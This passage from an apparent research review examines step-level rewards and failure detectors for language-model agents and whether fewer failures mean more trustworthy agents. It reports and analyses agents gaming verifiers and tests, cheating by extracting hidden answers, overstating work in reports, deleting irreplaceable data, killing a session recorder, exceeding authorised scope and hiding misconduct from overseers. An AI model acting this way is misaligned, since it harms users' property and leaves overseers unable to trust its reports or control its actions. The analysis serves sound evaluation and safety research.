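|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the code | +1 | +1.58 | −1 | −0.42 |
| 2. Query the database | +1 | +1.58 | −1 | −0.42 |
| 3. Edit the code | +1 | +1.58 | −1 | −2.73 |
| 4. Run a test | +1 | +1.58 | −1 | −2.73 |

The step credit shifts most of the penalty to the last two steps of the failed run, although the sound steps still get a small penalty. If *w* were 2, the sound steps would get a small reward (+0.15) instead. If both runs had failed with the same step scores, GRPO alone would give every step zero, but the step credit would still give the sound steps +0.58 and the others −1.73.

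### Step scores from an untrained judge

Fan and colleagues took their scores from Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. It reads the task and a log of the agent's actions and the environment's replies, then estimates the probability that each step made progress. They did no training on labelled steps. The log's last line shows whether the attempt succeeded, so the scorer has information that a live detector would lack.

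The agent was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the step credit raised its success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms like those used in training (95% confidence interval for the gain, 17 to 30 points) and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms (23 to 35 points). Each figure is an average over three training runs. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, success rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Most of the WebShop test goals also occurred in training, but success was also higher with the credit on goals kept out of training (77.0%, compared with 69.2% without it, in single runs).

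Comparing against plain GRPO makes the judge's contribution look larger than it is. GiGPO, which compares different actions taken in the same situation, reached 86.3% success in the familiar rooms using outcome rewards alone. That accounts for 20 of the 24 points of improvement without a judge. Adding the judge's scores to GiGPO raised success to 91.3%.

Scoring a full ALFWorld training run took less than $20 of calls to the decision model and under 2% of the running time. Because the agent learned to finish sooner, training with the scores took less time overall than training without them. Fan and colleagues found that a frontier language model, Claude Sonnet 5, cost tens to hundreds of times more than the decision model when judging collections of runs with known errors, which suggests that using it for the same training run would cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

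Scout would probably fall in between, because it writes an analysis before giving its verdicts. Rahman and colleagues capped these analyses at about 8,000 tokens during Scout's own training. At that length, analyses of all 19,200 attempts in an ALFWorld training run would total about 150 million tokens. The agent could generate at most about 250 million tokens in the same run, but it has fewer than half as many parameters as Scout, so Scout could use more computation than the agent's own attempts. With a much larger agent, Scout would add relatively little computation.

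### Signals from the environment and from other attempts

In *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored steps without a judge. Their program gives a step +1 if the environment's reply shows an effect, such as an opened drawer, and −1 if it shows that nothing happened. It adds a penalty when the last few steps have all failed or brought no visible progress. The resulting score sets a weight that multiplies the step's return, which is the reward the agent collects from that step onwards, with later rewards counting for less.

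Of these methods, this one comes closest to flagging mistakes, but it acts mainly on successful runs. If a failed run earns no reward, its return is zero at every step, so weighting it has no effect. The agent can therefore learn which steps were wasted in a successful run, but not where an unrewarded run began to fail.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, Huo and colleagues report 95.3% success on ALFWorld, compared with 92.0% for HGPO, the method they modified. The gain may partly reflect tuning, because they copied the HGPO figure from earlier work and their own results ranged from 89.9% to 95.3% depending on the settings. When they removed either of the two signals, the agent did slightly worse than HGPO alone. Their improvement for a 7-billion-parameter model is even less certain, because the HGPO results they report for that model are identical to those for the smaller one.

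Comparing an agent's attempts at the same task can also show where a run went wrong. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) merges eight attempts into a map of the situations the agent reached. It labels a situation a milestone if successful attempts pass through it, and a trap if only failed attempts reach it, either several of them or one repeatedly. It then rewards movement towards milestones and penalises movement towards traps, giving more weight to the milestones and traps with stronger evidence.

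It then compares actions taken from the same situation. Suppose that in all eight attempts at the invoice task, the agent finds the wrong totals in the database. In three attempts it then edits the calculation, and two of those succeed. In the other five it edits the printing code and fails. The success rates are 67% and 0%, so training favours editing the calculation. No verifier has to identify the bad edit, as long as the final check includes the database.

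MileGPO succeeded on 94.6% of new ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91.5% when Qian and colleagues reran GraphGPO, an earlier method that uses the same kind of map. Success fell to 89.7%, below GraphGPO, when MileGPO weighted all milestones and traps equally and didn't compare actions. Many situations on the way to a success are incidental, and rewarding the agent for reaching them adds noise.

MileGPO also depends on different attempts reaching identical situations. In ALFWorld and WebShop, about 74% of steps start from a situation that several attempts share. Two attempts to repair a large program rarely leave all the files in the same state, so the method would probably have fewer comparisons to learn from there.

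### Rewards from the agent's own attention

Rahman and colleagues suggest that an agent could eventually locate its own failures. *ATTNSR* (2026) moves toward this by using the agent's own attention to divide credit among its steps. Starting from the last step, the method traces which earlier steps the model attended to, then which steps it had attended to when producing those, and so on. Steps that receive more attention get a larger share of an extra reward.

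The outcome determines whether that reward is positive or negative. The total for a run is

0.25 × confidence × (outcome − recent average outcome),

where confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the attention is concentrated on particular steps and consistent across the model's layers. If the recent average is 0.8 and a run fails, the method spreads a penalty of at most 0.2 over the steps before the last. In the invoice run, much of it would probably fall on the edit at step 7, because the later steps built on that edit. The sound database query might receive a large penalty too. Attention can suggest that a step mattered, but it can't show that the step was wrong.

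The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that also trains a second network to predict future reward. With outcome rewards only, the agent solved 250 of 274 held-out ALFWorld tasks. With attention-based rewards, it solved 266 (*p* = 0.002). With a control reward that gave more credit to later steps regardless of their content, it solved 253, so how the reward is divided seems to matter. The control also left out the confidence term, which may account for part of the 13-task difference.

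Two other Qwen models gained 3.3 and 7.7 points on ALFWorld. But the improvement on ScienceWorld's simulated experiments, from 28.6% to 30.9%, was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the method produced no detectable gain on WebShop. Each comparison used one training run per method.

The same paper also tests TARL, which is closer to the proposed use of Scout because it has a language model judge every turn. The agent trained with TARL solved 265 of the ALFWorld tasks, one fewer than the agent trained with the attention method. The agent trained with AgentPRM, which uses a separate model to estimate each step's promise and progress, solved 252, hardly more than with outcome rewards alone. Both are the paper's own adaptations of other groups' methods, again with a single training run each, so the results may not show either method at its best. The TARL result is still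 some of the most direct evidence that a judge's step scores can improve an agent.

In ATTNSR, the agent has no part in judging whether its work succeeded. An agent that judged its own work would be much easier to mislead, as the passing tests in the invoice run show.

### Did finding mistakes produce the gains?

The table gives the main results, in percent of tasks solved.

| Method | Model trained | Compared with | ALFWorld | WebShop | Repeats | Added cost |
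|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Outcome rewards only (GRPO) | 66.3 → 90.0 | 59.1 → 72.2 | 3 training runs (2 for GRPO on WebShop) | Under $20 on ALFWorld |
| *ATTNSR* | Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome rewards only (PPO) | 91.2 → 97.1 | 40.2 → 41.0 | 1 training run | No extra model; time and memory not measured |
| Huo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | HGPO, copied figures | 92.0 → 95.3 | 71.5 → 75.9 | 3 test seeds | No extra model |
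| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GraphGPO, rerun | 91.5 → 94.6 | 74.8 → 78.6 | 3 test seeds | No extra model calls |

The gains can't be compared across rows because the baselines differ. The baselines in the last two rows, HGPO and GraphGPO, are stronger than the others because they already divide credit among steps. Scores for training on outcome rewards alone also vary. Huo and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both reprint a GRPO score of 77.9% on ALFWorld, whereas Fan and colleagues measured 66.3% with the same model. All the agents were small, and they worked on simulated tasks that usually take a trained agent fewer than 20 steps.

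None of these rewards depends on finding the first mistake. Fan and colleagues' scorer estimates progress, not correctness. Reading the same file twice makes no progress but does no harm, while the edit at step 7 may look like progress until someone checks the database. In their first round of ALFWorld training, the scorer gave an average of 0.48 for going to a new place, 0.14 for returning to an old one, and 0.06 for actions with no effect.

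In the nine groups where every attempt failed, 21% of steps went somewhere new or opened or handled an object. Among the 10% of steps that received the most credit, the share was 93%. The agent was therefore learning largely from what it had done right in failed runs. The preference for new places may also have made it less direct. It solved 53% of tasks in familiar rooms within ten steps, compared with 63% for GiGPO, although it solved more than GiGPO by the 50-step limit.

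Scout's labels could teach an agent to avoid editing. Under Rahman and colleagues' definition of a mistake, reading a file is always correct. Suppose a third of an agent's steps are edits, 15% of the edits are wrong, and a perfect verifier gives 1 to correct steps and 0 to wrong ones. Under Fan and colleagues' formula, a correct step gets a credit of +0.23 and a wrong one gets −4.36. Every read gets +0.23, while edits average −0.46. Training would push the agent to read more and edit less, even though the verifier is perfect and the task requires an edit.

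Fan and colleagues met this problem on WebShop. Their untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so buying scored 0.08 on average and searching 0.46. In a pilot run, the number of attempts ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds of training. They solved the problem by comparing each step only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases. Grouping steps this way is fairly easy on a shopping site with a handful of buttons. In a terminal, a single command can read, edit and delete files at once, so someone would have to decide what counts as the same kind of step.

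### Training on corrected runs

A developer can also use located mistakes to make corrected runs, then train the model to imitate those runs with supervised training instead of rewards. To correct the invoice run, the developer could keep the first six steps, replace the edit at step 7, and let the agent continue until the database check passed. The corrected run would show the model what to do when it sees the wrong stored totals.

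A run in which the agent recovered without help can teach a model how to notice a problem and repair it. But a model trained to imitate the whole run will learn the mistake along with the repair. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 44% of the solved software runs contain a flagged mistake, so a developer who trained on every successful run would be using some of those mistakes as examples of good work. With step labels, the developer can keep a mistake in the context, so that the repair makes sense, but leave it out of what the model is trained to imitate.

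False alarms would do less harm in this use of Scout than in a reward. A false alarm would remove one sound step from the examples, which matters little if there are plenty of others, whereas in reinforcement learning it would discourage the model from taking that step. The model would still imitate any mistakes Scout missed, as it does now.

Corrected runs are harder to collect than ordinary successes. In Dubey's repair experiment, naming the failed check rescued 25 of 120 runs. The agent could probably almost do those tasks already, so the corrected runs would teach it little about harder ones. A fair test would compare corrected runs with the same number of ordinary successful runs on the same tasks. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra examples rather than the corrections.

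### Learning to satisfy the verifier

The strongest objection to training on a verifier's judgements is that the agent may learn to satisfy the verifier instead of doing the work. Random verifier errors mostly slow training down, because they sometimes reward and sometimes punish the same behaviour. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because training reinforces whatever behaviour they reward.

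Suppose an agent facing a certain kind of bug makes a proper repair 40% of the time, an obvious mistake 40% and a subtle mistake 20%. The verifier flags every obvious mistake and no subtle ones, but it also wrongly flags 10% of proper repairs, perhaps because they involve larger changes. If an unflagged attempt earns a reward of 1 and a flagged one earns 0, the average rewards are 0.9 for proper repairs, 0 for obvious mistakes and 1 for subtle ones. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the probability of a behaviour by *e* raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

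| Rounds of training | Proper repair | Obvious mistake | Subtle mistake | Approved by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 56% |
| 3 | 57% | 4% | 39% | 90% |
| 10 | 42% | <1% | 58% | 96% |
| 30 | 9% | <1% | 91% | 99% |

The agent improves at first because the verifier eliminates the obvious mistakes. After that, the verifier's false alarms give subtle mistakes a small advantage over proper repairs, and this advantage grows with training. The verifier's approval rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the agent was still improving.

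If the verifier never raised false alarms, the outcome would be less extreme. Proper repairs and subtle mistakes would both earn a reward of 1, so their ratio would stay at two to one, and the agent would end up making proper repairs 67% of the time and subtle mistakes 33% of the time. It would be a better agent than before, but it would make subtle mistakes more often.

Fan and colleagues measured one such case when they replaced the decision model with a simple rule. The rule gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent soon stopped taking actions with no effect, but it began to look around, check its inventory and examine objects more often. Those actions scored 1 but didn't help with the task.

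Success rose briefly and then fell. After 60 rounds, the agent solved 11% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37% with outcome rewards alone and 72% with the decision model's scores. This was one training run with a deliberately crude rule, so it shows that training can fail this way, but not how often it would with a verifier like Scout.

The decision model held up better during training. In the first 25 rounds of one run, failed attempts almost never had a higher average step score than the typical successful attempt. But the decision model's input included whether each attempt had failed, so this is a weak test for exploitation. Those verdicts were also always correct, because the simulator determines whether a household task is complete. In the invoice run, if the agent's own tests were the final check, the log would end with a report of success, and the decision model might then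 score the bad edit as progress.

### How to make exploitation harder

The most common protection is to combine step scores with an outcome reward, which works if the outcome check catches what the verifier misses. In the example above, suppose the two count equally, and the outcome check passes all proper repairs and half of the subtle mistakes. Proper repairs then earn 0.95 on average and subtle mistakes 0.75, so training favours the repairs. If the outcome check passes more than 90% of subtle mistakes, training again favours the mistakes.

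Fan and colleagues also combined their rule with an outcome reward, but the agent still exploited the rule, probably because most groups of early attempts failed completely. In those groups, the outcome reward was no higher for one step than another, so the rule provided nearly all of the signal about how to act.

Another option is to score a run by its worst step instead of the total. Suppose a run has ten steps that score 0.9 each and one mistake that scores 0.1, for a total of 9.1. Adding ten harmless file reads that also score 0.9 would raise the total to 18.1 but leave the minimum at 0.1. Using the minimum would therefore remove the incentive to pad a run with easy steps, as the agent did under Fan and colleagues' rule. It would not penalize a subtle mistake that the verifier scores at 0.9. It would also make false alarms more harmful, because a single one would give a sound run a low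 score.

Developers can also retrain the verifier as the agent changes. People would label a sample of the agent's latest runs, including ones the verifier approved, and the verifier would learn from the mistakes it had missed. Annotators needed 27 minutes per run for Who&When, and at that rate 200 runs would take 90 hours. Repeating that several times during training would weaken the claim that the verifier is cheap, although one round of labels might serve several agents.

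Whatever the reward, developers need a check that plays no part in training. Fan and colleagues measured task success separately, which is how they discovered that the agent was exploiting their rule. In ordinary work, people could do the same by inspecting a random sample of finished jobs. In the example above, subtle mistakes rise from 20% to 39% of runs after three rounds, and inspecting 100 runs before training and 100 after would usually detect the change. A rarer failure would need a much larger sample.

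Using Scout's verdicts as rewards carries an additional risk because Scout reads the agent's written thoughts as well as its actions. Penalising misconduct that a verifier detects can teach an agent to hide it instead of stopping. With Scout, the agent could get higher rewards by writing more convincing reasons for the same bad edit. Fan and colleagues' scorer uses only actions and the environment's responses, so training on its scores would not directly reward or penalise the agent's reasoning. A developer could restrict Scout in the same way, but Scout was trained to judge steps with the thoughts included and might be less accurate without them.

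## Would agents that fail less often be more trustworthy?

People need more than a high success rate from an agent before they leave it alone with their files, money or customers. Suppose that on a second attempt at the invoice task, the agent corrects every total in the database and then, without being asked, emails all the customers about the error. The attempt would pass a check of the totals, but the company would probably hesitate to run the agent unsupervised again.

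### The parts of trustworthiness

In their study of failed multi-agent runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues separate three outcomes that a single success rate combines. Task completion means that the agent achieved the goal. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action was authorised and that the run broke none of the task's fixed conditions, such as leaving other customers' accounts unchanged. Safe termination means that the agent stopped or handed over to a person in a way the task allows. These outcomes need separate measures because they can conflict. For example, an agent that stops at the slightest doubt rarely does harm but also rarely finishes a task.

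Adding consistency and honest reporting gives five parts that a developer could measure separately.

| Part | In the invoice task | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent success | The stored totals are right after every attempt | Share of tasks solved in all of several attempts |
| Staying within authorised limits | The agent changes the billing program and nothing else | Share of runs with an unauthorised action |
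| Avoiding irreversible harm | The agent copies the database before editing it | Share of runs that destroy something nobody can restore |
| Honest reports | The final report lists the tests the agent ran and what they covered | Share of reports that claim work the agent didn't do or hide a gap |
| Knowing when to stop or ask | The agent asks whether to reissue old invoices | Share of unclear or impossible tasks where it asks or stops, and share of ordinary tasks where it does so needlessly |

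Even measuring an agent's success takes more than its average success rate. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks, while another has an independent 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If both try every task five times, the first solves 80% of the tasks all five times, while the second does so for only about 33%. Users of the first agent can also learn which tasks not to give it.

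A pass or fail result can reveal little about what an agent did, as a run described by Wang, Wen and colleagues shows. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A benchmark would record one failed task, but whoever ran the chat system would also have a renamed account to fix, because the agent never restored it.

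### Harm in runs that succeed

Rahman and colleagues audited all their runs for unsafe actions, including runs that solved the task. They used a keyword scan to find candidates, then had a language model read the whole run to judge whether each one was unsafe. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, they found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

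In one run that passed its check, an agent was building a project when the disk filled up. It made room by deleting the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The agent was working on a benchmark, so presumably no real research was lost, but the same command would have destroyed real work on a scientist's computer. In another run that passed, an agent fabricated a result instead of computing it. A third agent killed the process recording its session, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved.

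Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on the judge. The paper's counts imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate is between one in 380 and one in 80. At those rates, a company whose agents solved 1,000 jobs a week would lose something permanently in 3 to 12 of them. The true number could be higher, because the judge checked only the candidates that the keyword scan had flagged. Rahman and colleagues report that a simple text search would miss 77% of the unsafe actions, so their own scan must have searched for a much broader set of words, and it may still have missed some.

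### Do the mistake labels capture harm?

A detector trained on Rahman and colleagues' labels would probably overlook much of this harm, because they count a step as a mistake only if it takes the task away from any path that could still solve it. Deleting someone else's experiment frees disk space and leaves the task solvable, so it wouldn't count. Reading a confidential file wouldn't count either, because the definition covers only decisions that change something. The prompt for the frontier judges is even narrower. They are told to flag a step only if it contributes to a wrong outcome or prevents a correct solution, which seems to exclude harmful steps in successful runs.

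The labels partly support this. Of the 65 unsafe actions, about 35 (54%) occurred in steps that the annotators marked correct and the other 30 or so in steps marked incorrect, so the annotators did not ignore harmful steps altogether. Their scheme for classifying mistakes also includes "destructive action" and "scope creep", meaning work beyond the task. But an annotator may have marked a deletion as incorrect because the agent needed the files later, in which case the label reflects damage to the task and not to anyone else's property.

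The 3 to 14 runs in which the agent did harm and still solved the task matter most for this argument. Rahman and colleagues don't report separately how the annotators labelled the harmful steps in those runs. More than 54% of those steps were probably marked correct, since they didn't prevent a solution. The team is releasing the step labels, so anyone who repeated the audit could check.

Scout's training reward makes the problem slightly worse, because Scout loses the whole reward if it flags any step in a run without a labelled mistake. If annotators marked every step of a solved run correct, including one that deletes the experiment, Scout would lose its reward for flagging the deletion. The training data contain at most a few dozen such steps, so this penalty probably has little effect on Scout's behaviour. The larger problem is that Scout gets almost no reward for learning to recognise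 harm as such.

Scout's design would allow separate safety labels, so that a step could be marked as both right for the task and unsafe. The audit is a start, but unsafe actions are rare. Rahman and colleagues' runs contain 65 known unsafe actions in about 75,600 steps, or one per 1,160 steps. A detector that caught all 65 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other steps would raise about 755 false alarms, and only 8% of its alarms would be correct.

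Developers could collect more examples by designing test tasks that tempt the agent to do damage, such as one with a nearly full disk and an irreplaceable folder on it. They would also have to record what the agent was allowed to do, because the same deletion can be routine housekeeping in one job and a disaster in another. Some limits don't need a detector. If the harness blocks every deletion outside the project folder, the agent can't delete the experiment, even if a verifier would have failed to flag the deletion.

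### Success by cheating

An agent can also pass more tests by cheating, and a benchmark that checks only the result records this as an improvement. METR (2026) found this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

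The model's 50% time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure (95% confidence interval, 5 to 40 hours), 71 hours if it discarded those attempts (13 to 11,400 hours), and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these a robust measure of what Sol can do.

The lowest figure is the most relevant to a customer, because a program that passes a test by reading the answer is useless outside the test. It may still understate the model's ability, since an attempt that ended in cheating doesn't show whether an honest attempt would have succeeded. But a developer who looked only at the share of tests passed would overestimate by a factor of more than 20 the length of the jobs Sol can be trusted to do.

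METR also warns that the wording of a task and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's rate is not fixed, and clearer rules might reduce it.

### Reports that overstate the work

Someone who doesn't read the record of a run depends on the agent's final report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) tested these reports by asking agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, then comparing each report with the record of what the agent opened. This comparison doesn't require guessing whether the agent meant to deceive.

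In 67.9% of runs, the agents did not read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. About 55% of all runs therefore ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. Requiring agents to delegate to subagents led them to read more files, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

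The report in the original invoice run was false in a different way. The agent had run its tests and they had passed, but it was wrong about what they showed. Catching the edit at step 7 would have prevented that report. But catching such errors wouldn't stop an agent that reads 30 of 40 files without error from reporting that it has read them all.

Research by agents has the same problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a better way of training language models. The target was the improvement achieved in a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that improvement after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable 5 achieved none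 of it.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary randomly from run to run, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Both models noted in their reasoning that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol didn't mention them.

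Owen and Bye do not call this deliberate cheating, since confusion or incoherent behaviour could also explain it. They also note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but described the new methods in detail without mentioning that these did little or already existed. A detector that looked for false statements could miss this. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

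### Do better agents behave better?

These examples show that agents can score well and still mislead people, but not that the problem grows as agents improve. A Carnegie Mellon study suggests that it shrinks. Nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, and EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports integrity defects in 114 of the 135 papers. According to Inc. Russia, the most common defect was a description of work that the system hadn't done. Inc. Russia also reports that GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers with no integrity defects, GPT-5.6 Sol six, Claude Opus 5.5 four and the other six systems none. The three systems that produced defect-free papers also came closest to meeting the scientists' requirements for the work itself.

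In this study, the systems that did the best work also wrote the most honest papers. One reason may be that a system that can do the work has less need to make it up. However, GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, including its own, and may have favoured those. Scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that failing less often does not always make an agent more trustworthy. OpenAI shelved the model's planned release in September 2026. The model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting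 its actions. These press accounts give no scores, so the size of the decline is unknown.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. But an obstacle may be a fault or a deliberate limit. A missing program and a denied permission may both appear as error messages, and an agent that has learned to keep trying may look for a way around either.

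This matters for failure detection because a detector usually makes an agent more persistent. When a harness reports a failed attempt and sends the agent back, it prompts the agent to find another route to the goal. If the detector flags lack of progress but not unauthorised actions, repeated alarms could push the agent towards a route it isn't allowed to take. None of the repair experiments described earlier measured whether this happens.

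Benchmarks also give agents little chance to show that they know when to ask for clarification. Rahman and colleagues' scheme includes a type of mistake in which an agent guesses at an unclear instruction instead of asking, but they found no examples among 6,967 mistakes. Agents probably had few reasons to ask, since benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and nobody to answer questions.

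### How failure detection could make agents safer

Better failure detection could still reduce harm, even if the labels cover only the task. Rahman and colleagues found that many unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents deleted files or freed resources to keep going. An agent that corrects its mistake at step 7 may finish before it runs out of resources. This indirect benefit would probably be greatest in runs like the one that ended with the deleted experiment.

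Irreversible actions need to be checked before they run, because an alarm raised after an agent has deleted the only copy of a file can't bring it back. The harness would have to send each proposed command to the verifier first and hold back the ones that look dangerous. Scout's labels suit this fairly well because they don't rely on hindsight. The verifier couldn't count on the agent to express doubt, because agents acknowledged the risk in only 3% of the unsafe actions.

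Reports are easier to check if the harness keeps a complete record. A simple program can compare the list of files an agent opened with the list it claims to have reviewed. In the Carnegie Mellon study, some papers gave figures that contradicted the system's logs. A program could also detect these contradictions if the logs were well organised.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study of 936 research agents. When the agents were evaluated only on the text of their papers, they often overstated null findings (results that showed no effect) and overlooked errors in their code. One group of agents set up its own journal, where running the code and data revealed flaws that text-only review had missed. Agents also routinely corrected their preliminary claims in public, so they don't inevitably overstate their findings when other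 agents can see and criticise the work.

Detection could also make human review faster. Annotators needed 27 minutes per run for Who&When. At that rate, a reviewer with ten hours a week can read about 22 runs. If a detector cut the time to five minutes by flagging the few steps worth reading, the same reviewer could cover 120. But the time saved depends on the detector being right, and a reviewer who read only the flagged steps would miss unsafe actions elsewhere. It would be safer to use some of the time saved to read a random sample of runs in full.

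### Would people check less?

People may check less carefully once most of the visible errors are gone. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and it is a familiar problem among people who supervise reliable automatic systems, such as pilots using an autopilot. People who supervise agents would plausibly behave the same way, but the studies discussed above did not measure reviewers' attention.

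An agent that fails less often can leave people with more uncaught failures. Suppose an agent fails on 20% of jobs, and a reviewer checks 80% of all jobs and spots every failure in those. Failures then go uncaught on 4% of jobs. If the failure rate falls to 10% and the reviewer, reassured, checks only 40% of jobs, the share with uncaught failures rises to 6%.

A detector also changes which errors are left to find. Suppose 100 of an agent's runs fail, 60 for obvious reasons and 40 for subtle ones. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious failures and 30% of the subtle ones. A detector then lets the agent repair every obvious failure before the reviewer sees it.

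| | Failures left | Caught by the reviewer | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100 | 66 | 34 |
| Detector, reviewer equally careful | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Detector, reviewer catches 10% of subtle failures | 40 | 4 | 36 |

The detector eliminates 60% of the failures but reduces the number that get past the reviewer by only 18%, even if the reviewer is as careful as before. If the reviewer becomes less careful, more failures get through than without the detector. These numbers are invented, but the effect should occur whenever a detector and a person are good at finding the same errors.

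METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. Fewer alarms could therefore mean that an agent is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of alarms alone.

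### A test of trustworthiness

To test whether failure detection makes agents more trustworthy, an experiment could measure all five parts at once. The same agent would attempt the same new tasks under four conditions: alone, with blind retries, with a detector trained on task mistakes, and with a detector trained on both task mistakes and separate safety labels. The last three conditions should have the same computing budget so that blind retries can again control for luck.

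Many of the tasks would contain a planted temptation or dilemma. In a version of the invoice task, the agent could have access to the company's email but permission only to change the billing program. Other tasks could have a full disk, an instruction with two reasonable meanings and a person available to answer questions, or a goal that the agent can't reach without breaking a rule. Each would have a matching version without the difficulty, so that an agent couldn't look trustworthy by refusing or asking about everything.

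Planted temptations would also reduce the number of runs the experiment needs. If 1% of ordinary runs did irreversible harm, showing that a detector had halved the rate would take about 4,700 runs per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If temptations raised the rate to 20%, about 200 runs per condition would be enough to detect a fall to 10%. However, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about being evaluated, and an agent that recognises a planted temptation may behave better than usual. The researchers should therefore also audit a sample of ordinary runs.

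The detector should not be used to score the runs. Programs could compare the files, accounts and messages before and after each run, and check the final report against the full record. People who didn't know which condition a run came from would judge the remaining cases. Before the experiment, the researchers would set the largest acceptable decline in each part. A detector that raised the success rate by ten percentage points but doubled the number of unauthorised actions would make the agent more capable but less trustworthy.

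A second trial would test whether people review work less carefully when they see fewer errors. Researchers would randomly assign people to spend several weeks reviewing finished jobs with either many or few visible errors, and would plant the same number of hidden faults in both sets. They would record how long each person spent on each job and what share of the planted faults that person found. If the people with the cleaner jobs found fewer of the faults, weaker supervision would cancel part of the detector's benefit.
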